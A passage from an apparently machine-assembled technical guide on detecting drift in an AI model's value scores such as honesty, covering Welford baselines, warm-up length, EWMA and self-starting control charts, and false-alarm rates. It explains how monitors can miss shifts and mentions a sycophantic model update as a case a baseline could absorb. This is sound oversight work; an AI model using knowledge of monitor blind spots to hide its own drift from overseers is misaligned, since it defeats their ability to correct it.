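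Unlike Welford's forward update, removal requires the program to store every score in the window for later subtraction, which gives up the saving in memory. Removal can also leave errors that outlast the scores that caused them. *How to Compute a Moving Sum* (Maslen and Rockmore, 2025) shows that if one undefined value enters a sum maintained by adding and subtracting, every later sum is undefined too, even after the value has left the window. A very large value can cause similar but subtler errors through rounding. In an extreme test in *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026), a million plain additive updates on values with a mean of a million and a standard deviation of 1 led to an error of 23%.

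The web article *efficient and accurate rolling variance* suggests occasionally doing a full recalculation as a check. For a window of a few hundred batches, it seems simpler to recalculate from the stored scores every time, which takes well under a second.

### Why the running mean is slow to show a change

Welford's method suits a baseline because it gives every score equal weight and its estimate of the mean becomes more stable as data accumulate. The nth score moves the mean by only 1/n of the difference between that score and the previous mean.

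It also makes the running mean a poor detector of recent change. Suppose honesty averages 0.80 over 100 batches, then falls permanently to 0.77. Twenty batches later, the running mean is still 0.795. It reaches 0.785, half the drop, only 100 batches after the fall, which is 25 days at four batches a day. If the fall had come after 1,000 batches, the running mean would have needed 1,000 more to reach 0.785.

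Meanwhile the standard deviation grows, because it now includes the difference between the old and new levels. After 100 batches at each level, it is about 0.025 instead of 0.02. A typical new batch was 1.5 standard deviations below the mean just after the fall, but is now only 0.6 standard deviations below it. An operator who keeps updating the baseline can therefore miss a lasting change, which is the main argument for freezing it.

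A related mistake is to add a new score to the baseline before comparing it with the baseline. Cohorte AI's documentation lists the steps in this order. If the baseline held 29 observations, a new score 3.5 standard deviations from their mean would then have a z-score of only 2.9, below the program's threshold of 3. The program should calculate the z-score before updating the baseline.

### How long the warm-up should last

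A short warm-up can give a badly wrong baseline. The five scores in the table had a standard deviation of 0.0316. If the series' true standard deviation were 0.02, five scores would still give an estimate of 0.0316 or higher about 4% of the time.

For n independent, normally distributed batches, the standard error of the mean is the true standard deviation divided by √n. The relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1 / √(2(n − 1)).

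| Warm-up batches | Days at four a day | Error of the mean, in standard deviations | The same in honesty points | Relative error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.0045 | 16% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 10% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 7% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.0010 | 4% |

These are typical errors, and about one warm-up in three will have larger ones. Halving the error takes four times as many batches, so going from 20 to 100 batches is practical, but going from 100 to 400 takes another 75 days.

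Errors in the baseline affect the control limits and therefore the false-alarm rate. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) finds that smaller warm-ups make early false alarms more likely. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that some charts need very large warm-ups to behave as designed. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulates warm-ups of 25, 50 and 100 samples for a different type of chart and recommends at least 100 where false-alarm performance must be guaranteed. None of these works used value scores, but 100 batches seems a reasonable minimum here too.

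Each batch adds less information about the mean if neighbouring batches resemble each other. If each batch has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further batch, 100 batches estimate the mean only about as well as 54 independent ones. Cohorte AI's program is an extreme case. It requires 30 samples for its warm-up but takes a new one at every event from a rolling five-minute window, so successive samples share most of their data and a busy agent might finish the warm-up within seconds.

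The warm-up should also cover complete cycles of anything that affects the scores. Tschisgale and Wulff found regular cycles in GPT-4o's performance, so four full weeks (112 batches) would be better than 100 batches, which could include four Mondays but only three Sundays.

The monitor can't raise an alarm until the warm-up ends, so a long warm-up can miss early changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors on long dialogues. One monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. With the dialogue history included, an early collapse began inside the reference period, so the baseline contained part of the change the monitor was meant to detect. An operator with a probe set can avoid some of this delay by running the warm-up before release, since probes don't need users. The program should also save the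 count, mean and sum of squares to disk, or a restart will force a new warm-up.

### Outliers and a check for stability

One bad batch during warm-up can make the baseline much less sensitive to drift. Suppose 100 batches have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and then the judge fails halfway through the next batch and records the missing scores as zeros, giving that batch an average of 0.40. The mean falls only to 0.796, but the standard deviation rises to 0.0445. A later drop in honesty to 0.74 would then have a z-score of about −1.3 instead of −3.

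*AdaptLSTM* (2026), a system for forecasting demand on cloud computers, first calculated its reference error from training data that included periods with no load. These inflated the average so much that the drift detector never triggered in normal operation, and the developers had to take the reference from other data. They also found that they had averaged errors differently in the reference and in live use. A value monitor could have the same problem if its warm-up used batches of 50 probes and later batches had 200, because the averages of smaller batches are noisier.

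The operator should remove a warm-up batch if there is a known fault, such as an outage or a failed judge, and record the reason. Removing batches merely because they look extreme makes the baseline too narrow. If the scores are normally distributed, discarding everything more than two standard deviations from the mean makes the estimated standard deviation about 12% too small.

If a value scores exactly 1.00 in every warm-up batch, its standard deviation is zero and its z-score is undefined. Cohorte AI's program returns no result in this case, so with a frozen baseline it would never raise an alarm for that value, however far the score later fell. Harder probes are the best remedy, though the operator could also set a small minimum for the standard deviation.

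Even without outliers, the model may have changed during the warm-up. To check, the operator should plot the scores in order and compare separate Welford statistics for the two halves. With 50 batches in each half and a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.02 × √(2/50) = 0.004. A gap of more than about 0.008 would occur by chance in one in 20 stable warm-ups. The standard deviations are less precise, so one can exceed the other by 30% without much cause for concern.

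Suppose honesty fell steadily from 0.83 to 0.77 over the 100 batches. The first and second halves would average about 0.815 and 0.785, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The overall standard deviation would be about 0.026, because it would include the decline as well as the noise.

Another check uses only the differences between neighbouring batches, which a slow decline barely affects. The average size of these differences, divided by 1.128, estimates the standard deviation if the scores are normal and independent. Here the estimate would be about 0.02, and the gap between it and 0.026 would be a sign of the trend. But if neighbouring batches are correlated, the two estimates can differ even in a stable series.

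Comparing halves can miss a dip that starts and ends within the warm-up, or a change near one end. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2023) describes a more thorough approach that stores Welford statistics at each point in time and uses Chan and colleagues' formula to compare the data before and after every possible change point. The operator could apply this to the warm-up, but should use a stricter standard than for a single comparison because some of the 99 possible splits will look unusual by chance. If the warm-up fails, the operator should look for the cause and restart it once the scores have settled.

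None of these checks shows whether the stable behaviour is good. An operator who began a warm-up on 26 April 2025, just after the GPT-4o update, might have found steady scores and adopted a sycophantic model as the baseline. Someone should therefore read a sample of the warm-up responses before accepting the baseline.

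## Smoothing the scores and comparing them with the baseline

Welford's running mean has no "forgetting mechanism", as *Online adaptive estimation of mean and variance* (2013) puts it. An EWMA forgets old batches gradually, because it always gives the newest one the same share. If xₜ is the latest batch average and Eₜ₋₁ is the previous value of the EWMA, the new value is:

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

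The smoothing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The series' starting value, E₀, is usually the baseline mean. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, the manual for a commercial statistics program, likewise uses the target value.

The same formula can be written as Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − Eₜ₋₁), which is Welford's update of the mean with λ in place of 1/n. With λ = 0.1, every batch moves the EWMA as strongly as the tenth batch moves a running mean.

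### The weights

Replacing Eₜ₋₁ with its own formula, then doing the same for Eₜ₋₂ and so on, gives:

Eₜ = λxₜ + λ(1 − λ)xₜ₋₁ + λ(1 − λ)²xₜ₋₂ + … + λ(1 − λ)^(t−1)x₁ + (1 − λ)^t E₀

With λ = 0.1, the newest batch has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. The weights always add up to 1, so if every score equals the baseline mean, the EWMA does too. The ten newest batches account for 65% of the weight and the 22 newest for 90%. A batch loses half its weight every 6.6 batches, or about 1.6 days at four batches a day.

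### The control limits

To set limits, the operator needs to know how much the EWMA varies when the model hasn't changed. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of lecture notes, derives this from the expanded formula. Suppose the batch averages are independent and have the same variance, σ². The variances of independent terms add, and multiplying a term by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. E₀ is a fixed number and contributes nothing, so:

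Var(Eₜ) = σ²λ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + … + (1 − λ)^(2t−2)]

The terms in the brackets form a geometric series, whose sum is [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] / [1 − (1 − λ)²]. The denominator equals λ(2 − λ), and one λ cancels:

Var(Eₜ) = σ² · λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]

After many batches the last bracket is close to 1, and the variance settles at σ²λ/(2 − λ). With λ = 0.1 this is σ²/19, the same as the variance of a plain average of 19 batches. Some software therefore lets the user specify λ as a "span". *EwVar*, in the Python library Screamer, uses a smoothing weight of 2/(span + 1), so a span of 19 gives λ = 0.1.

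The honesty series has a baseline mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the long-run standard deviation of its EWMA is 0.02 × √(0.1/1.9) = 0.00459. The limits lie L of these standard deviations above and below the mean, where L is the limit multiplier. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) pairs λ = 0.1 with L = 2.814, which gives a false alarm about once in 500 batches on average. The limits are 0.80 ± 2.814 × 0.00459, or 0.787 and 0.813.

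The limits should be narrower at the start because the EWMA begins at a fixed value and has accumulated little noise. After one batch, it contains only a tenth of that batch's random error.

| Batches since the start | Standard deviation of the EWMA | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.7944 | 0.8056 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.7924 | 0.8076 |
| 5 | 0.0037 | 0.7896 | 0.8104 |
| 10 | 0.0043 | 0.7879 | 0.8121 |
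| 20 | 0.0046 | 0.7872 | 0.8128 |
| Long run | 0.0046 | 0.7871 | 0.8129 |

With these exact limits, the first batch raises an alarm if it scores below 0.744, which is 2.814 standard deviations under the mean. With the long-run limits, it would have to score below 0.671. Montana State University recommends the exact limits because they detect an early change sooner. The gain depends on the size of the change. If honesty had already fallen by 0.04 when monitoring began, the expected EWMA would cross the exact limit at the second batch and the long-run limit at the fourth. For a fall of 0.02, it would cross the exact limit only one batch earlier than the long-run limit.

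The variance formula assumes independent batches, and according to *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries*, correlated data cause extra false alarms. If neighbouring honesty batches have a correlation of 0.3, as in the warm-up example, the EWMA's long-run standard deviation is about 0.0061, so limits meant to be 2.8 standard deviations from the mean are only 2.1 away. Normality matters less, because averages of many scores tend to be closer to normally distributed than the scores themselves.

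Notation can cause larger errors than either assumption. Some authors apply the weight to the previous average and write Eₜ = βEₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ, so their β = 0.9 means λ = 0.1. *Incremental calculation of weighted mean and variance* (Finch, 2009) uses both alpha and a separate constant, *a*, equal to 1 − alpha. A reader commenting on the forum page *Timeline for Standard Deviation of an Exponentially-weighted Mean* warns that telling them apart takes very careful reading. Other differences are harmless once noticed. For example, SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* uses r and k for λ and L.

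An operator who mistook β = 0.9 for λ = 0.9 in both the recursion and the limits would get limits of 0.749 and 0.851, and the monitor would take about 23 batches on average, instead of about ten, to report a lasting fall to 0.78. If the mistake affected only the recursion and the limits stayed at 0.787 and 0.813, almost half of all ordinary batches would raise an alarm. The operator can check for the mistake by feeding the program a score 0.10 above the current EWMA, which should raise the EWMA by 0.01.

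### A fall of 0.02, batch by batch

Suppose the mean honesty score falls from 0.80 to 0.78 and stays there. A typical batch now scores one standard deviation below the baseline mean, but about one batch in six scores that low even when nothing has changed. The expected EWMA after t batches is 0.80 − 0.02(1 − 0.9^t). The table compares this expected value with the EWMA for ten invented scores. The long-run lower limit for the EWMA is 0.7871.

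| Batch after the fall | Score | z-score of the batch | EWMA | Expected EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.5 | 0.7990 | 0.7980 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −1.5 | 0.7961 | 0.7962 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.7965 | 0.7946 |
| 4 | 0.76 | −2.0 | 0.7928 | 0.7931 |
| 5 | 0.78 | −1.0 | 0.7916 | 0.7918 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −2.5 | 0.7874 | 0.7906 |
| 7 | 0.81 | +0.5 | 0.7897 | 0.7896 |
| 8 | 0.77 | −1.5 | 0.7877 | 0.7886 |
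| 9 | 0.79 | −0.5 | 0.7879 | 0.7877 |
| 10 | 0.77 | −1.5 | 0.7861 | 0.7870 |

Both versions cross the limit at the tenth batch, two and a half days after the fall. No single batch is three standard deviations from the baseline, so a rule that checked each batch separately would not have raised an alarm. Real scores could easily cross the limit several batches earlier or later.

The delay also depends on where the EWMA is when the model changes. If a run of batches that scored high by chance had raised it to 0.812, just inside the upper limit, the expected crossing would come at the fifteenth batch, an effect statisticians call inertia.

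Once the EWMA has crossed a limit, it often stays outside for several batches. Those later batches add less evidence than they seem to, because each EWMA value includes nine-tenths of the previous one. Montana State University warns that the pattern rules for ordinary control charts, such as several points in a row on one side, assume independent points and don't work on an EWMA chart.

The operator also has to decide what to do when a batch is missing, perhaps because the judge was offline. JMP can either continue from the last EWMA or restart at the target value. Continuing is usually better here, because a restart after the ninth batch in the table would have moved the EWMA from 0.788 back to 0.80 and discarded nine batches of evidence.

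### A frozen baseline with an EWMA chart

The simplest way to combine the two calculations is to run Welford's method during the warm-up, freeze the result, and use it for the centre and limits of an EWMA chart. The program in the worked example uses this design and runs a separate copy for each value.

```
# Warm-up
n = 0; m = 0; S = 0
for each warm-up batch average x:
    n = n + 1
    d = x - m
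    m = m + d / n
    S = S + d * (x - m)

# Freeze the baseline
centre = m
sigma = sqrt(S / (n - 1))

# Monitoring
E = centre; t = 0
for each new batch average x:
    t = t + 1
    E = lambda * x + (1 - lambda) * E
    width = L * sigma * sqrt(lambda / (2 - lambda)
                             * (1 - (1 - lambda)^(2*t)))
    if E < centre - width: report "value has fallen"
    if E > centre + width: report "value has risen"
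```

This design assumes that there are enough warm-up batches and that they show the model's accepted behaviour. An EWMA chart is particularly sensitive to a wrong mean. After 100 warm-up batches, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.002, which is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single batch but 0.44 standard deviations of the EWMA. One of the limits is then about 2.4 EWMA standard deviations from the true mean instead of 2.8, so false alarms on that side become more common.

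Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated how estimated limits affect a chart of single measurements. With perfectly known limits, charts ran for an average of 370 measurements until a false alarm, with a standard deviation of 370. When the limits were estimated from 100 measurements, the average rose to 574 and the standard deviation to 1,217. A few charts with overly wide limits ran for a very long time and raised the average, even though many others gave false alarms early.

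Quesenberry recommends at least 300 measurements. At four batches a day that would take 75 days, so the four-week warm-up of 112 batches is a compromise. His charts didn't use smoothing, but the arithmetic above suggests that an EWMA chart needs at least as much data.

SNAGLINE, an open-source monitor for AI agents, applies a similar design to tool response times. It uses Welford's method to estimate each tool's normal response time and then freezes that baseline. It uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead of an EWMA. The chart adds up deviations beyond a small allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The default warm-up of five samples is far too short for value scores.

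SNAGLINE also sets a minimum standard deviation of one millisecond or 5% of the mean, so that trivial changes in a tool with almost constant response times don't trigger alarms. An operator adapting the code for value scores would need to change both figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a minimum of 1.0 would make alarms practically impossible, and 5% of a mean of 0.80 is 0.04, twice the real spread of the honesty series.

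### A self-starting chart

A self-starting chart avoids the long warm-up by comparing each new score with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier scores, then smoothing the results. Hawkins published a self-starting CUSUM chart in 1987, and Quesenberry published formulas for his Q charts in 1991. These charts work from the third observation on.

If n earlier scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the first step is to calculate:

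T = √(n/(n + 1)) × (x − m)/s

The square root corrects for the error in m, which makes x − m slightly more variable than x. The standard deviation is also an estimate, so for normally distributed scores T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. The second step replaces T with Q, the z-score that has the same probability below it in the standard normal distribution as T has in the t distribution. If the scores are normal, independent and stable, the Q values are also independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

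The five honesty scores from the Welford example show how much this matters early on. The first four (0.80, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.82) have a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.0258. The fifth, 0.76, has an ordinary z-score of −1.94, and multiplying that by the square root of 4/5 gives T = −1.73. With three degrees of freedom, the probability of a result at least that low is 9.1%, which corresponds to Q = −1.34. The fifth score is therefore less unusual than its z-score suggests, because four scores are too few to estimate the normal range well.

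```
n = 0; m = 0; S = 0
E = 0; t = 0
for each batch average x:
    if n >= 2 and S > 0:
        s = sqrt(S / (n - 1))
        T = sqrt(n / (n + 1)) * (x - m) / s
        p = probability of a value below T
            in a t distribution with n - 1 degrees of freedom
        Q = normal z-score with probability p below it
        t = t + 1
        E = lambda * Q + (1 - lambda) * E
        width = L * sqrt(lambda / (2 - lambda)
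                         * (1 - (1 - lambda)^(2*t)))
        if E < -width or E > width: report the value and direction
    update n, m and S with x        # Welford's method
```

The long-run limits are ±0.646 for λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, whatever scale the judge uses. Maboudou-Tchao and Hawkins (2011), in *Self-Starting Multivariate Control Charts For Location And Scale*, say the attraction of self-starting methods is exact control from the start, meaning that the false-alarm rate is correct from the beginning. A frozen baseline from a small sample cannot achieve this.

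The running mean and standard deviation keep including new scores after the model has changed, which makes a shift harder to detect. Suppose honesty falls by 0.02 after 100 stable batches. The expected E crosses the lower limit at about the twelfth batch, slightly later than with a frozen baseline. If the fall comes after only 20 stable batches, the expected E reaches about −0.52 and then moves back towards zero, so the monitor may well never report it. *Short‐run statistical process control* likewise finds that Q charts sometimes detect a sustained shift too slowly, and proposes modifications.

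A self-starting chart therefore suits the first weeks of monitoring, when the alternative is no alarms. The operator can switch to a frozen baseline once there are enough stable batches. Quesenberry ran his simulations partly to find out when this switch is safe, and he arrived at the figure of 300.

Scores that are far from normally distributed need a different version of the chart. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* describes one that ranks new observations among the earlier ones and converts the ranks to normal scores, so the shape of the distribution matters much less. On a textbook series of 30 batches with five observations each, its EWMA crossed the limit at batch 23 and stayed outside. An earlier method gave almost the same result but needed a reference sample of 100 observations. Ranks could help with a value such as harm avoidance, where many batches might score close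 to 1.00. But they discard how large the differences are, so a catastrophic batch counts the same as one only slightly worse than all the others.

*Welford Change Detection*, a component of the open-source data-stream toolkit Apache StreamPipes, is a simpler related tool. It tracks the mean and standard deviation with Welford's method and feeds the z-scores into a CUSUM. Its documentation describes no correction for small samples, so its first alarms may be unreliable.

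### An EWMA as the baseline

The third combination instead uses the EWMA as the baseline and tests each raw score against it. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* gives a statistical precedent, a chart that uses the EWMA as a moving centre line with variable limits. This makes sense when the normal level changes over time. The EWMA serves as a forecast of the next score, and a score far from the forecast suggests that something has just changed.

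The program also needs a measure of recent spread. Finch derived an update that does for the EWMA what Welford's method does for the ordinary mean. If d is the new score minus the old EWMA, V is the exponentially weighted variance and α is the smoothing weight, then:

new V = (1 − α)(V + αd²)

OpenJDK, the open-source version of the Java programming platform, cites Finch's formula in its code for tracking sequences of numbers.

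Behavioral AI, an open-source JavaScript library by David C. Cavalcante, uses this general approach to monitor AI agents. It keeps an EWMA baseline for each measured feature, with a smoothing weight of 0.05, and begins testing after 50 observations. A z-score of 3 counts as a warning and 4.5 as critical. To prevent false alarms after a period of little variation, the library doesn't let the standard deviation in the z-score fall below the long-run Welford estimate. For example, if the recent standard deviation of the honesty series shrank to 0.01, a score of 0.77 would have a z-score of −3, but with the long-run estimate of 0.02 the z-score is −1.5.

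The library reports a finding from the z-score test only after two consecutive results are out of range, so one extreme score does not trigger it. While any finding is open, the baseline stays frozen so that abnormal data cannot enter it. The finding closes after five consecutive results well within range. If the change was deliberate, the operator can call a function that rebuilds the baseline from recent data.

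Here is a simplified version of the z-score test for an honesty series, using the library's default settings. E, V and the Welford statistics come from the warm-up.

```
alpha = 0.05; count = 0; finding = false
for each batch average x after the first 50:
    spread = max(sqrt(V), Welford standard deviation)
    z = (x - E) / spread
    if z < -3 or z > 3: count = count + 1
    else: count = 0
    if count >= 2: finding = true; report the value and direction
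    if finding is false:
        d = x - E
        E = E + alpha * d
        V = (1 - alpha) * (V + alpha * d^2)
        update the Welford statistics with x
```

This test is useful only if the changes worth reporting are large and abrupt, because a moving baseline gradually follows slower ones. It would almost never report the 0.02 fall in honesty. Immediately after the fall, a single batch has only about a 2% chance of scoring more than three standard deviations below the baseline, and the chance of two such batches in a row is about one in 2,000. But the test also gives very few false alarms. With a fixed baseline and normal, independent scores, two consecutive batches would both be more than three standard deviations from the baseline only about once in 137,000 batches.

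Behavioral AI has a separate test, Page-Hinkley, for sustained shifts. The test accumulates deviations much as a CUSUM does and, according to the documentation, catches shifts of about 1.5 to 3 standard deviations. A fall of 0.02 in honesty is only one standard deviation, which is below even that range.

The documentation includes a simulated run of 160 turns (completed agent steps), with the warm-up shortened to 30 turns. Response time and tool failures begin rising gradually at turn 96. At turn 113, the library forecasts that response time will become critical if the trend continues. It issues its first drift warning at turn 139, 43 turns after the change began. If the baseline had been updating at every turn, 89% of its weight would by then come from turns after the drift started, so freezing it at the warning would preserve a baseline that mostly reflects the drift.

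The forecast came much sooner than the warning, which is a good reason to examine trends as well as levels. But this is one run on artificial data, with a fixed random seed and a drift that the developer designed. The documentation's claim that the alert came "days before a human would have noticed" has no support, since the simulation involved no human observers. The output also doesn't show which test produced the warning at turn 139, so the run is weak evidence for the z-score test.

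Behavioral AI's features include response time, cost, token count, tool use and errors. It does not measure values and never receives the text of prompts or replies, so a sycophantic model could have normal figures for every feature. An operator could use the same design for value scores but would have to supply the scores and choose new settings. The Rust library nexus-stats contains a more general detector that combines an EWMA baseline with a Welford standard deviation.

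For a probe set, the frozen baseline with an EWMA chart seems the best default. The questions don't change, so the normal level should stay fairly stable, and the operator wants to detect small, lasting shifts. A moving baseline is easier to justify for live traffic, where the mix of topics changes, though averaging by topic with fixed weights addresses that problem more directly.

### Changes in spread

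A model can also become more erratic while its average stays the same. Suppose the honesty batches still average 0.80 but their standard deviation doubles to 0.04. The EWMA becomes noisier and will cross its limits more often, and the program will wrongly report that honesty has risen or fallen.

An exponentially weighted variance can detect the change directly. Montana State University describes two versions. When the baseline mean is fixed, the program smooths the squared deviations from it:

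Vₜ = λ(xₜ − 0.80)² + (1 − λ)Vₜ₋₁

When there is no fixed mean, the deviations are measured from a moving average, as in Finch's update.

For normal, independent batches, the version with a fixed mean approximately follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with (2 − λ)/λ degrees of freedom, which is 19 for λ = 0.1. Tables of that distribution give limits for √V. If the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of crossing each limit at any batch, the limits for the honesty series are 0.0107 and 0.0304. The square root of the expected V passes the upper limit at the sixth batch after the standard deviation doubles to 0.04.

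A shift in the average also increases V. A lasting fall of 0.02 would eventually raise √V to about 0.028, close to the upper limit, so the operator should check the EWMA chart before concluding that the model has become erratic. An alarm at the lower limit also deserves attention, because an unusually small spread might mean that the model has begun to give the same stock reply to every probe, or that a cache is returning old answers.

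Batch averages can hide a change in the spread of individual scores. If every reply used to score 0.8 for honesty, and now half score 1.0 and half score 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but half of the users are getting noticeably less honest answers. In a batch of 200 replies, the new variation adds only about 0.014 of sampling error to the average.

To detect this, the program can calculate the variance of the 200 scores in each batch and apply an EWMA to those variances, starting from their average during the warm-up. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* notes that inertia is a smaller problem on this kind of chart than on a chart of averages, because a variance can't fall below zero.

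Large batches make such a chart quite sensitive. If the scores are roughly normal, the variance of a batch of 200 has a relative error of about 10%, and smoothing with λ = 0.1 reduces this to 2.3%. A lasting 10% rise in the variance of single responses would then be more than four standard deviations of the smoothed series, even if the average honesty score did not change.

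## Choosing the threshold: false alarms against delay

The honesty chart's settings, λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, suit an operator who can tolerate a false alarm once in 500 batches and wants to catch a lasting change of about one standard deviation. Each operator should first decide what false alarm rate is tolerable and what size of change to catch, based on staff time and harm to users, and then choose λ and L.

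### How many false alarms, and how small a change

An alarm may cost someone a full day of reading replies, rescoring stored answers and checking whether the judge or the system prompt has changed. If the operator can spare three days a year for alarms that turn out to be false, four batches a day allow one false alarm in 1,460 / 3 = 487 batches. The average run to a false alarm should therefore be about 500 batches, or 125 days. (This is for one value. Charts for several values share the same staff, so each needs wider limits.)

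False alarms can also lead staff to play down the signals and miss a genuine change, a "cry wolf" effect that Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) warn of in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*. They set their charts to an average of 350 observations before a false alarm, as a compromise between staff confidence and sensitivity.

The smallest change worth detecting is easier to judge by counting the affected replies than by looking at the score. If average honesty falls by 0.02, a batch of 200 replies loses four points in total. This would happen if eight replies that used to state a business plan's main weakness plainly, scoring 1, now mentioned it only in passing, scoring 0.5. In a product that answers 100,000 such questions a day, about 4,000 people a day would get the weaker answer, and about 10,000 would get it during a delay of ten batches.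 An operator who finds that acceptable can look only for larger changes. Statistical tables give changes in standard deviations of the batch average, which for honesty is 0.02.

A longer run before a false alarm adds surprisingly little delay in detecting a real shift. For several run lengths, Lucas and Saccucci found the λ and L that minimize the delay for a given shift. The last three columns show the resulting average delay in batches.

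| Average run to a false alarm | The same at four batches a day | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 days | 17.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 75 days | 24.9 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 125 days | 28.7 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 days | 34.3 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 500 days | 40.1 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 years | 47.7 | 15.2 | 4.8 |

Raising the average interval between false alarms from 500 to 5,000 batches removes nine in ten of them, and a shift of one standard deviation takes only five batches longer to detect. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 19 batches longer, or almost five days. An operator whose investigations are expensive should probably aim for an interval of 1,000 or 2,000 batches rather than 500. The estimates for very long intervals are less reliable, though, because they depend on rare extreme scores, where real scores are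 most likely to depart from the normal distribution.

### Why the error rate of a single test misleads

If the tests are independent, the average number of batches until a false alarm is 1 divided by the chance of one on each batch. *CUSUMMean Exp*, an online guide to control charts, accordingly equates an error rate of 5% with a run of 20 observations and 1% with a run of 100. People used to significance tests may choose the 5% rate, but at four batches a day it would give a false alarm every five days on average.

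For an EWMA, the average time between false alarms isn't the reciprocal of the fraction of batches outside the limits, because successive values share most of their data. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, the EWMA of a stable model lies outside the limits 0.49% of the time, which would suggest one false alarm every 204 batches, but the true average is one every 500. The crossings come in clusters, and an operator investigates each cluster once. Louw and colleagues' chart therefore ignores further signals for a set number of observations after each alarm.

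The gap between the two measures grows with the amount of smoothing. An unsmoothed chart and one with λ = 0.03 can both average 500 batches to a false alarm, but the chance of being outside the limits at a given batch is 0.2% for the first and 1.5% for the second. Two operators who both chose "1% limits" but smoothed differently would therefore get very different numbers of false alarms.

Individual waits for a false alarm vary widely around the average run. Lucas and Saccucci found that, except for very short runs, these waits nearly follow a geometric distribution, like the wait for a six when rolling a die. If the average is 500 batches, about a fifth of charts give a false alarm within four weeks, half do so within 87 days, and about one in 20 gives none for a whole year. A false alarm in the second week is therefore poor evidence that the limits are wrong.

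### How to calculate the run length

Xie describes the general task as choosing a threshold that controls false alarms under a reference regime. For an EWMA, no simple formula converts a desired average run length into a value of L, as Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) point out in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*. It is easier to find the average run length for a given L, so the operator picks a value of L, calculates the average run length, and adjusts L until it matches the desired one.

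Simulation is the most flexible way to find the run. This program works in standard deviations from the baseline:

```
runs = empty list
repeat 10,000 times:
    E = 0; t = 0
    repeat:
        t = t + 1
        x = random draw from a normal distribution
            with mean = shift and standard deviation = 1
        E = lambda * x + (1 - lambda) * E
    until E is beyond +/- L * sqrt(lambda / (2 - lambda))
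    add t to runs
report the average of runs
```

The result is the average run to a false alarm when the shift is 0, and the average delay in detecting a fall of one standard deviation when the shift is −1. Waits for a false alarm roughly follow a geometric distribution, so their standard deviation is about as large as their average. With 10,000 repetitions, the estimated average run to a false alarm is therefore accurate to within about 1%, or five batches if the average is 500. With 100 repetitions, the error would be about 10%.

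The Markov-chain method calculates N, the average number of batches to a false alarm, without random numbers. For example, a rule might check each batch separately and raise an alarm if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If nothing has changed, the chance that a batch raises no alarm is 0.9973. The wait includes at least one batch, and with probability 0.9973 it then starts again, so N = 1 + 0.9973N, which gives N = 1 / 0.0027, or about 370. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, the manual for a statistics add-in, gives 370.4.

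For an EWMA, the chance of an alarm depends on the current value. If the EWMA of the honesty series is at 0.79, the next batch triggers an alarm by scoring below 0.761, which has a chance of about 2.6%. If the EWMA is at 0.80, the batch would have to score below 0.671, which is practically impossible. The method therefore cuts the space between the limits into narrow slices and gives each slice its own average wait. If pⱼₖ is the chance that the EWMA moves from the middle of slice j into slice k, then:

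Nⱼ = 1 + pⱼ₁N₁ + pⱼ₂N₂ + … + pⱼₘNₘ

Each pⱼₖ comes from the normal distribution. The weighted average moves from slice j to slice k if the next score lies between (a − (1 − λ)Eⱼ)/λ and (b − (1 − λ)Eⱼ)/λ, where a and b are the edges of slice k and Eⱼ is the middle of slice j. With m slices, a computer solves m equations for m unknown waits. The wait from the middle slice is the average run. Lucas and Saccucci solved the equations for between 51 and 83 slices and extrapolated to infinitely many. Their results agreed with an earlier, independent calculation to about three significant digits.

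Most operators can use existing software. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a free package for the programming language R, computes run lengths and finds the limits that give a chosen run length. It also handles a mean that drifts steadily instead of jumping, which may be closer to how a model's values change.

Software can understate the delay if the limits start narrow and widen, as they do in the monitoring program above. For such limits, with λ = 0.05 and a false-alarm run of 370, SigmaXL gives an average delay of 6.76 observations for a shift of one standard deviation. But that figure assumes the shift was present from the first observation, when the limits were narrowest. A model usually changes later, after the limits have reached full width, and the delay is then closer to the 11 batches that Lucas and Saccucci give for fixed limits.

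### Choosing λ and L

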